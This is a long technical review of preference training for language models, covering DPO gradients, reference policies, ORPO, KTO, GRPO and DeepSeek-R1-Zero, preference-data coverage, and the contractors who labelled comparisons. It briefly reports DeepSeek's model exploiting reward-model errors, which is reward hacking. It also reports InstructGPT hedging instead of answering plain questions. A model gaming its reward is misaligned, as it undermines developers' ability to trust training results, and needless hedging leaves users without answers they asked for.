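Write *u* for the chosen response's probability ratio between the trained model and the reference, and *v* for the rejected one's. The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$L = -\log \frac{u^\beta}{u^\beta + v^\beta}$$

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, differentiated this loss with respect to each ratio and compared the results:

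$$\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}\right| = \frac{v}{u}$$

At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is equally sensitive to changes in each. Once *u* has doubled and *v* has halved, the loss is four times as sensitive to a change in *v* as to an equal change in *u*. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid rejected responses faster than it teaches the model to write chosen ones.

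One analysis uses the derivatives of the DPO loss to explain why DPO depends on good supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It maps the size and direction of the gradient for every combination of the probabilities a model gives to the chosen and rejected responses. If the starting model gives both responses a low probability, the gradient at first does not clearly favour raising the chosen one. If it gives both a high probability, the gradients are small at first, so the model learns slowly.

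The paper contains no experiments, and the map is limited because it sets both reference probabilities to 1, which imitates training without a reference model. In ordinary DPO, every model begins at *u* = *v* = 1, so the initial values of *u* and *v* cannot explain the dependence on the starting model.

The derivatives of the loss with respect to the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses are equal in size and opposite in sign, so doubling the chosen response's probability reduces the loss exactly as much as halving the rejected one's. The loss depends on how much these probabilities change relative to their starting values, not on the starting values themselves. If training makes a short chosen response a thousand times as likely, the contribution to the loss is the same whether its probability started at one in ten thousand or one in ten million. But in the first case the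 model now writes the response one time in ten, and in the second only once in ten thousand attempts.

This gap between relative change and actual behaviour also appears in models that have had SFT. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained an SFT version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences supplied by GPT-4. They then checked on held-out pairs whether DPO had raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and whether the model now gave the chosen response the higher probability.

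| β | Chosen response gained on the rejected one | Chosen response is the more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

With β at 0.1, DPO made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one in most pairs, but the model still gave the rejected response a higher probability in about half of them, often because the starting gap was too large. For example, the rejected response might start out *e*<sup>30</sup> times as likely as the chosen one just because the chosen one is longer, so its probability is a product of more token probabilities. The loss on a pair falls to about 0.13 when β times the change in log odds reaches 2. At β = 0.1, this takes a change of 20, which leaves the rejected response *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as likely. At β = 0.05, it takes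 a change of 40, which is enough to make the chosen response more likely.

A smaller β can also hurt performance. Liu, Liu and Cohan got the best results from their SFT models with β at 0.01 or 0.02, and performance fell quickly just below the best value. The β of 0.1 in Raghavendra and colleagues' main experiments was rather high by this standard, although the tasks and training set-ups differed.

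### How pushing one response down can lower another

The DPO loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, an effect that researchers call likelihood displacement. It is less obvious why the chosen response's probability would fall when training on this loss pushes it up.

A language model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so lowering one token's probability raises the total for the others. When gradient descent lowers the log probability of one token, it raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of them gets the largest increase.

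The table uses invented numbers to show one large step (of size 1) that lowers the probability of a rejected token. The first model usually continues with more questions, as a base model might, and the second has had enough SFT to favour the start of an answer.

| Next token | Base model | After the push | SFT model | After the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts another question | 90.0% | 95.3% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
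| Starts a good answer | 9.9% | 4.7% | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| Rejected token | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The rejected token was already rare, so making it rarer gained little. In the base model, doing so mainly halves the probability of the good answer and makes the model's old response more likely. The same update makes the good answer more likely in the SFT model, because it is already the most likely answer there.

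DPO pushes the probability of the chosen response up while pushing that of the rejected response down. Where the two responses first differ, both pushes apply to the same set of probabilities and their side effects cancel. After that point the preceding text differs, so each push has separate side effects. Because the parameters are shared, a push in one context also changes the probabilities in the other. Whether the chosen response ends up more or less likely depends on how the model represents the two responses, so this simple calculation cannot determine the outcome. Feng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which DPO struggled most to teach the preferred response when the two responses had nearly the same wording.

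In Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments with Mistral 7B, DPO generally lowered token probabilities. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response token had the largest drop in probability, and the drop was larger with a smaller β. At the best β, responses were about 75% longer than before DPO. A model that is less likely to stop may keep generating text after it has completed its answer. This could be one reason the base model repeated itself in the boots problem, although Raghavendra and colleagues did not measure the probability of stopping.

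### Using a stronger model as the reference

In DPO, a developer with a weak starting model could use a better model as the reference policy instead of a copy of the starting model. This changes the training target. With a large β, the trained model should come to resemble the reference, so DPO partly copies a stronger model's preferences between responses.

Liu, Liu and Cohan tried this with two starting models that had already received SFT, Mistral 7B and the Llama 2-based Tülu 2 7B. Their stronger references were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table gives the best score for each combination on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's responses to those of a fixed baseline model.

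| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Mistral 7B scored 7.57 before DPO, so every reference helped it, but the instruct model from its own family helped most. The larger Llama model was by far the strongest reference, with a score of 34.40, yet it helped Mistral less than Mistral's own SFT version did. Tülu, by contrast, gained a little from the Llama reference and nothing from the Mistral reference. When β was 0.1 or lower, Tülu trained against the Mistral reference stopped producing usable text.

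With a suitable stronger reference, the best value of β also rose from 0.01 or 0.02 to 1.0. This makes sense if the penalty is pulling the model towards something better than its starting point. Removing the reference was less successful. Mistral 7B then scored 12.84, and its responses were about twice as long as with ordinary DPO.

Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference must be similar enough to the model being trained, perhaps because the two share a base model or come from related ones. This is only a reasonable guess, since they tested two starting models and two stronger references and had no reliable way to measure similarity in advance. A compatible reference does not need to share the model's vocabulary, since Llama 3 and Tülu 2 divide text into tokens differently.

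These results do not show that a better reference can replace SFT, because both starting models had already received it. The benefit also seems to have a limit, since the best Mistral model reached 20.25, while its reference scored 20.55 without any of this training. A developer with access to a compatible stronger model could instead have it write SFT examples, which would teach the weaker model whole responses.

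### When the demonstrations are wrong

SFT can also create a bad starting point. If the people who write the examples make mistakes, the model learns to give wrong answers in the right format. These mistakes become more likely as developers train models on tasks that are hard for people to do or check.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) examines models trained on unreliable demonstrations. DPO could still improve such a model when the comparisons reliably identified the better response, but it added little when the comparisons were unreliable too.

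Unreliable comparisons make β hard to set. Suppose SFT has left a model ten times as likely to give a wrong answer as the correct one. If annotators choose the correct answer 95% of the time, its reward under the Bradley-Terry model is about 2.9 higher than the wrong answer's. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 19, making it nearly twice as likely as the wrong one. If annotators choose correctly only 60% of the time, the reward difference shrinks to 0.4 and the odds improve by a factor of 1.5. The developer could recover the factor of 19 by lowering β to about 0.14. But on any prompt where 60% of the annotators prefer the wrong answer, the lower β would multiply the odds of that wrong answer by 19 too.

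A large β thus preserves the errors from SFT, while a small one lets the model learn the annotators' errors. The paper instead proposes iterative label refinement, which uses the comparisons to repair the SFT data. A model writes an alternative to each demonstration, and the comparison determines whether it replaces the original. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on the revised dataset and repeats the process. Each new model can differ greatly from its flawed predecessor because no penalty keeps the two close. It also learns by imitating complete responses, so it has no reward to exploit.

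Iterative label refinement did better than DPO both when language models simulated unreliable supervision and when people supplied it under time limits. The comparisons were more useful for correcting the demonstrations than for further training the model that had learned from them.

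## Can a stronger base model or a different training method remove the limit?

Base models did badly when trained with DPO on fixed sets of preference pairs, as did models as small as GPT-2 when trained with reinforcement learning. Several groups have since changed the method or the base model and trained usable assistants without a separate SFT stage. How much this proves depends on whether the new method still imitates good responses in some form, and on what the base model could already do.

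### Combining imitation and preference in one loss

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merged supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training into one stage. They had noticed that when they used SFT to train OPT-350M, a small open base model, only on the chosen responses in a public preference dataset, the rejected responses also became more likely, at nearly the same rate as the chosen ones. This happened because both kinds of response are dialogue, and SFT was teaching the model to write dialogue.

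Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), keeps the SFT loss and adds a term that separates the two responses:

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{1 - p(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{1 - p(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *p* is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, so a long response does not count as improbable just because of its length. The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the chosen response. The second term falls as the odds of the chosen response rise relative to those of the rejected one, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

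In practice λ is small; Hong and colleagues, for example, used 0.1 for Mistral 7B. At that value, if *p* is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, a small rise in the chosen response's log probability lowers the imitation term about twelve times as much as it lowers the preference term. ORPO is therefore mostly SFT on the chosen responses, with a mild push away from the rejected ones. It trains the model on every token of the chosen response, including any opening that both responses share, whose contribution would cancel in DPO. It also has no reference policy, so nothing in the loss ties the result to the starting model.

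On AlpacaEval 2, the 2.7-billion-parameter base model Phi-2 scored 6.35% after ORPO and 0.78% after SFT followed by DPO. Llama 2 7B scored 9.44% after ORPO, compared with 4.96% for Meta's RLHF-trained chat version. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the outputs of Llama 2 trained with SFT and DPO, so their two-stage baseline was probably not strong. The gap nearly disappeared against Zephyr β, a well-tuned Mistral model trained with separate SFT and DPO stages, which scored 10.99% to ORPO's 11.33%. Zephyr scored higher than ORPO on the first version of AlpacaEval.

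ORPO also did better on larger models. Judged by a reward model, it beat SFT followed by DPO in 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion.

These results make the separate stage look dispensable, but the imitation remains. ORPO needs chosen responses that are worth copying, just as SFT does.

### Why some losses cope better without SFT

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared the preference losses DPO, KTO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) on Mistral 7B, with and without an earlier SFT stage. The SFT data was UltraChat, 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, and the preference data was about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored below the SFT-only model on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it.

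The loss formulas may explain this, although Saeidi and colleagues did not test the explanation. DPO and IPO both depend only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, but IPO aims for a gap of a fixed size. A model can satisfy either loss by making the rejected response less likely. CPO adds an imitation term. *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of preference losses, groups CPO with ORPO because both have this term and neither uses a reference model.

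KTO contains no imitation term, which makes it the more interesting case. It treats each response separately. For a good response, the loss is

$$1 - \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z\right)$$

where *z* is β times the model's average divergence from the reference. This falls only if the good response itself becomes more likely than it was, by more than the general drift of the model. Pushing bad responses down does not help.

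When Saeidi and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Mistral instead, the ranking changed. IPO had the highest MT-Bench score at 7.60, KTO and DPO tied at 7.51, and CPO came last at 7.08. DPO and IPO did poorly only when they started from a base model.

Other benchmarks seem to show that SFT does harm:

| Method | GSM8k, from SFT model | GSM8k, from base model | MMLU, from SFT model | MMLU, from base model |
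|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 36.0 | 59.9 | 63.1 |
| CPO | 27.9 | 34.2 | 59.1 | 62.6 |
| IPO | 31.3 | 19.9 | 59.9 | 62.4 |

The model with SFT alone scored 26.8 on GSM8k and 60.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But the prompts on both tests included five worked examples, which show a base model what an answer looks like. The comparison also lacks scores for Mistral before fine-tuning, so preference training may have improved the base model, or training on UltraChat may have erased some of its knowledge.

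The case for KTO without SFT is therefore moderate, and in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments KTO needed some SFT much as DPO did.

### Reinforcement learning on a base model

The best-known model trained without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained it by applying reinforcement learning directly to a large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Every prompt began with the same text, which described a conversation in which an assistant reasons before answering. A program scored each response on whether its answer was correct and whether it used the required layout, and the reward was the sum of the two scores.

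The algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to one question, 16 in this case, and each response receives an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If one response out of 16 is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others −0.26. A rare success therefore has a strong effect on the update. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also partly offsets the vanishing gradient problem, because rewards of 0.49 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. However, it amplifies meaningless differences as much as real ones. When all 16 responses earn the same reward, the model still learns nothing from the group.

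Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, about 5.3 million in total. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

The starting accuracy of 15.6% matters as much as the final 77.9%. If the base model had a 15.6% chance of answering each training question correctly, 93% of the groups of sampled answers would include at least one correct one. With a chance of one in a thousand, only 1.6% would. So the starting model was well within the range where reinforcement learning can work. It had probably also been trained on the kind of text it needed to write, since *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the model's pretraining data included chains of thought.

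SFT uses the same training task as pretraining, so a worked solution or a question with a good answer teaches much the same thing in either stage. A base model may already have seen many instructions with responses during pretraining, so a model trained "without SFT" may still have had similar training.

R1-Zero was also a poor general assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within a response, was hard to read, and did less well at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers started with SFT on thousands of conversational examples, followed by reinforcement learning, a second, broader round of SFT, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that included rewards from preference data. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the model to exploit the reward model's errors.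 R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can learn to solve checkable problems without SFT, but DeepSeek still used SFT to build an assistant.

### Replacing the answer key with a reward model

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, came closer to testing preference training itself. They applied GRPO to two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on about 7,500 prompts from real users. An existing reward model, trained on preference data, scored the responses. In their main method, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reward model receives only the answer. They compared these runs with others that began with SFT on responses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated for 6,000 prompts.

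The table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks for the versions that reason before answering. One benchmark runs from −100 to 100, so the average can be negative. The last column shows scores for the assistant that the base model's developer released.

| Base model | Before training | GRPO only | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO | Developer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −28.7 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 35.4 | 10.1 |
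| Qwen2.5 7B | −20.8 | 29.0 | 18.8 | 34.7 | 23.1 |

Without any SFT, both models beat the developers' assistants on chat and also beat the versions trained only with SFT. This is the strongest evidence that preference rewards can turn a base model into an assistant. It also shows that not every preference method fails on base models the way DPO does. GRPO scores responses the model has just written, so it can reinforce each small improvement as it appears.

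Starting with SFT still gave better results, adding 19.8 points for Llama but only 5.7 for Qwen, whose base version was already better at chat. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had tuned it more heavily for benchmarks like these. A stronger base model may therefore need less SFT, but two models are too few to show a trend, and the SFT examples also passed on abilities from a much stronger model.

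The gains were also uneven. On IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, Llama rose only from 16.7 to 18.0 with GRPO alone, while Meta's assistant scored 23.8. In creative writing, Llama with GRPO alone reached 49.0, compared with 80.9 for the version that began with SFT. Language models judged the responses on the chat benchmarks, and they may favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model.

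The choice of reward model mattered about as much as SFT did. In runs starting from the SFT version of Llama, a newer reward model raised the chat average from 35.4 to 39.0, and a weaker one lowered it to 14.8, barely above SFT alone. Training without demonstrations relies more on the reward model, which must already be able to score good answers above bad ones.

### Does post-training only bring out what is already there?

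Many researchers explain such results by saying that post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. *LIMA* (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) supported this view by showing that SFT on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a 65-billion-parameter base model into a capable assistant. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that alignment training mainly changed stylistic words, and that a prompt with a few examples could draw similar answers from a base model without that training.

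The claim is almost impossible to refute if taken literally, because a language model gives every response some probability. It can be tested only if it specifies how many attempts the base model gets, which makes it a claim about coverage.

Some of the newer evidence fits the view that this training draws out knowledge already in the base model. After GRPO on chat prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues' Llama model went from 26.5% to 56.2% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. Guessing would score about 25%. Training on 7,500 prompts with a reward for good chat responses could hardly have added that much knowledge of chemistry and law. It is far more likely that the base model already contained many of the answers but failed to give them in a usable form.

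Mathematics is harder to classify. A model that solves 15.6% of competition problems has some of the ability, but the long checking and backtracking that R1-Zero developed may be more than a change of presentation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) examined this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up or moved ahead when each had hundreds.

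An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 100% and lowers B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 50%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

*ProRL*, which ran reinforcement learning for much longer and on more varied tasks, supports the opposite conclusion. It reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. The two results are compatible if short training mostly makes the solutions that the base model already finds more likely, and longer training sometimes builds new solutions from parts the model already has.

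The dispute applies only partly to preference data. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is useful when a program can pick out the correct answer. A user who asks for advice gets one response, and no program can find the best of 256, so preference training is mainly meant to make rare good responses common. ProRL's prolonged training is also harder to use with preference data, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts, while an answer key stays correct however long training lasts. DeepSeek's limit of 400 steps reflects that difference. But preference data can include responses from other models, so a developer isn't restricted to what the starting model writes.

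### Fresh responses or borrowed ones

Off-policy data, written by other models or by people, can include responses the model would never have produced, but DPO may then train the model on differences that have little to do with its own mistakes. On-policy data, written by the model itself, contain those mistakes but can include a good response only if the model can already write one.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed what happens when the developer collects new on-policy data each round. The current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge labels them, DPO updates the policy, and the new policy generates the next batch. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy is a simple function of fixed features of each response.

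Their coverage value compares how much the features vary among the target policy's responses with how much they vary among the current policy's. It is the largest ratio of the first to the second for any combination of features. A high value means the current policy's responses hardly differ in some respect in which the target policy's do, so comparing the current policy's responses reveals little about that respect.

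Coverage improves as the policy approaches the target. If *r* is the distance between their parameters, the coverage value is at most *e*<sup>2*r*</sup>. If *r* starts at 3 and halves each round, this bound falls from about 403 to 20 after one round and to 4.5 after two, so each batch is more informative than the one before.

To get within a distance ε of the target, on-policy DPO needs a number of pairs proportional to

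$$C \,\log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where *C* is the coverage value at the start. Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method restricted to responses from the initial policy needs a number proportional to *C*/ε<sup>2</sup>. With ε at 0.01, the factors multiplying *C* are about 4.6 and 10,000, ignoring constants. In their experiments on alignment tasks, on-policy DPO also outperformed the off-policy version and kept improving from round to round.

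However, both expressions contain *C*. The first batch still comes from the starting policy and must be large enough to provide some information about the target, so poor initial coverage still means a larger first batch. Fresh sampling gets the model to the target faster, but the target stays the same because the original model is still the reference. The model can't go further unless the developer also resets the reference or, as Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) do in *Pre-DPO*, repeats DPO with the first run's result as the reference.

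In the theory, the usefulness of responses borrowed from another model depends on that model's coverage of the target. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampling scheme, chosen before training, that combines designed comparisons with on-policy ones. In their setting, it removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage and needs only two rounds. Coverage is thus a property of the responses being compared, and a developer can improve it without first improving the model.

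### Learning from weaker models

Responses taken from other models can help even when those models are no better than the one being trained. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak model's responses over those of an even weaker one.

In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. SFT on the remaining preferred responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO instead, with the same responses each paired with a worse one, raised the average to 64.5.

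A second experiment isolated the effect with a trivial goal, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Preferring two over three reduced it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but nothing in them indicated how many to write.

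The main test used the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 after SFT. The original Tülu 3 recipe uses GPT-4o to pick the best responses from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. Geng and colleagues instead used one small model to write all the chosen responses and a smaller model from the same family to write all the rejected ones. Nobody judged individual pairs to label them, but in a check, GPT-4o's judgments matched the labels about 80% of the time.

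| Preference data | Chosen model's average | Tülu's average after DPO | Chosen model on GSM8k | Tülu on GSM8k after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. The best weak dataset matched the original one, but the model that wrote its chosen responses, Qwen2.5 3B, scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where Tülu scored 31.2. Some of Tülu's gain on MATH may therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The row for Qwen2.5 1.5B is a stricter test because that model scored nearly ten points below Tülu on GSM8k, and Tülu still gained almost four.

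Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Represent the correct rule, the better teacher and the worse teacher as vectors of length 1, written θ\*, θ<sub>*c*</sub> and θ<sub>*r*</sub>. A teacher's accuracy depends only on how closely its vector aligns with θ\*. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the teachers, and

$$\theta^* \cdot (\theta_c - \theta_r) = \alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

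where each α is a teacher's alignment with the correct rule. With alignments of 0.5 and 0.3, the teachers are wrong about 33% and 40% of the time. A student with an alignment of 0.8 is wrong only 20% of the time, yet the difference still points 0.2 of the way in the right direction. It also contains the teachers' errors. When there are many dimensions, these errors are usually unrelated to the student's own, so a moderate amount of training helps. Too much training teaches the student the errors as well.

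Across 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models, performance rose with the difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two datasets made Tülu worse than it was after SFT. Both took their chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and their rejected ones from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, and since even the rejected ones were better than Tülu's own, the model may have been unlearning good behaviour.

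These results remove one apparent limit, since a model can improve past the best response in its preference data. They do not show that a model can skip SFT, because every model that Geng and colleagues improved had already been instruction-tuned. Learning to be "more careful than this" helps a model that already answers questions, but a base model that continues the prompt with more questions must first learn to answer. Weak pairs would be poor training data for ORPO, because its imitation term would pull the model towards the weak responses.

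### Which limits move

Scale and better pretraining help most with the first obstacle, the failure to attempt an answer at all. DeepSeek-V3-Base could begin reinforcement learning with only a prompt, and Qwen needed SFT less than Llama did. The base model can also matter more than the choice of preference data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B the same SFT, then trained each on five public preference datasets with fixed settings. The best dataset raised Llama's average across 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, still below the 56.6 that Qwen scored before any preference training.

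Whether preferences can replace demonstrations depends on the training method. Adding imitation to the loss, as ORPO does, largely removes the limit if the chosen responses are good. GRPO with a strong reward model removes much of it without demonstrations, if the base model's attempts differ in quality. DPO on fixed pairs is still the method that depends most on its starting model. Using more pairs or fresher ones will not raise the ceiling set by β and the reference policy.

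Preference data can supply responses that the starting model does not write, and can train a competent model to produce better responses than any single example in the data. But the effects are often narrow. In experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, training Llama only on programming pairs raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on ARC, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1.

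The evidence is weakest for skills that the base model lacks altogether. The best evidence that training can create such skills comes from long reinforcement learning with an answer key, which preference data don't have. The controlled comparisons also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, so they cannot show how much SFT the largest current models still need.

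## Who has supplied the preference data?

Small teams of contractors supplied most of the preference judgements used to train the first commercial assistants. Volunteers, ordinary users and other language models have since supplied large amounts, under very different conditions.

### Small teams of contractors

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and answered delicate prompts. Ouyang and colleagues compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

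Nineteen of the contractors later answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Just over half gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, probably including some of the Bangladeshis, since the published list of ethnicities has no South Asian entry. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a review of what developers have published about six model families, repeats the Southeast Asian figure as the share of annotators based in that region, but OpenAI did not ask where they lived. All these percentages are uncertain because each respondent accounts for about 5 percentage points and half the team did not reply.

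OpenAI's earlier annotators, whom the company recruited and trained itself, were a different group. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 of the people who compared summaries for them and found that they were more likely to be White and American. The typical annotator at OpenAI seems to have changed considerably within two years, but the company still trained its reward model as if one person had made all the comparisons.

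InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. Suppose that every pair has a better response and that each annotator independently picks it with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.84. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and some have no better response, so this is only a rough guide to how noisy the labels are.

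Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test. Its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the first group's did, at 77.3%, and liked InstructGPT about as much. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time. The models had therefore learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. But all these annotators came from the same labour market, so the results don't show that the public would share their preferences. To save money, most comparisons were judged by just one contractor each, so most disagreements never appeared in the data.

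For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks, and later added some from Upwork. It had tried workers from other countries but thought the quality of their work was lower, a judgement based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. At first, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose its long-term workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, on the theory that people who write well also judge well.

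The project collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. If the same 20 people had supplied 80% of these throughout, each would have made about 6,500 choices on average. According to Chalkidis, 68% of Anthropic's annotators were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time, a rate Bai and colleagues called poor.

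Meta's *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, almost nine times Anthropic's total, but Meta published less than Anthropic did about the people who made its comparisons. Chalkidis found no figure for how many people there were, and no demographics.

Google published demographic tables for the annotators of LaMDA, an early dialogue model, although these annotators rated single responses instead of comparing two. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) noted that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented and that the annotators might not fully reflect the model's users.

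### Personal taste and written guidelines

Much of an annotator's paid work is applying a standard that the developer has written, so these choices are not a reliable guide to the annotators' own tastes. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the annotators' instructions for InstructGPT and settled borderline cases in a shared chat room, so they counted themselves among the people to whom the model was aligned.

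The same annotator can give opposite labels under different instructions. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a user asked for something dangerous, a contractor might correctly choose a detailed answer under the first rule and a cautious one under the second. For borderline cases in the evaluation, OpenAI advised contractors to choose the response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A contractor could faithfully apply this standard of good service while personally preferring a blunter or funnier answer.

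Annotation guidelines can also turn into habits in the model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a plain answer was available. When it was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, its answer was that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility, a readiness to admit uncertainty. In their explanation, annotators rewarded caution, and the reward model learned to score it highly even where it was useless.

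Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. Bai and colleagues let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that a variety of opinions would make up for less consistent labels. They did tell workers that lying isn't helpful, and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

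For the harmfulness data, workers were asked to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then pick the *more* harmful of two responses. These choices were not preferences in the everyday sense, and to train a harmless assistant, the developer has to favour the response the worker did not pick.

Meta controlled the standard more tightly. Candidates had to meet Meta's criteria on at least 80% of a test about sensitive topics. In another test, they had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. These tests excluded people who consistently disagreed with the team. Annotators then judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, each with its own guidelines.

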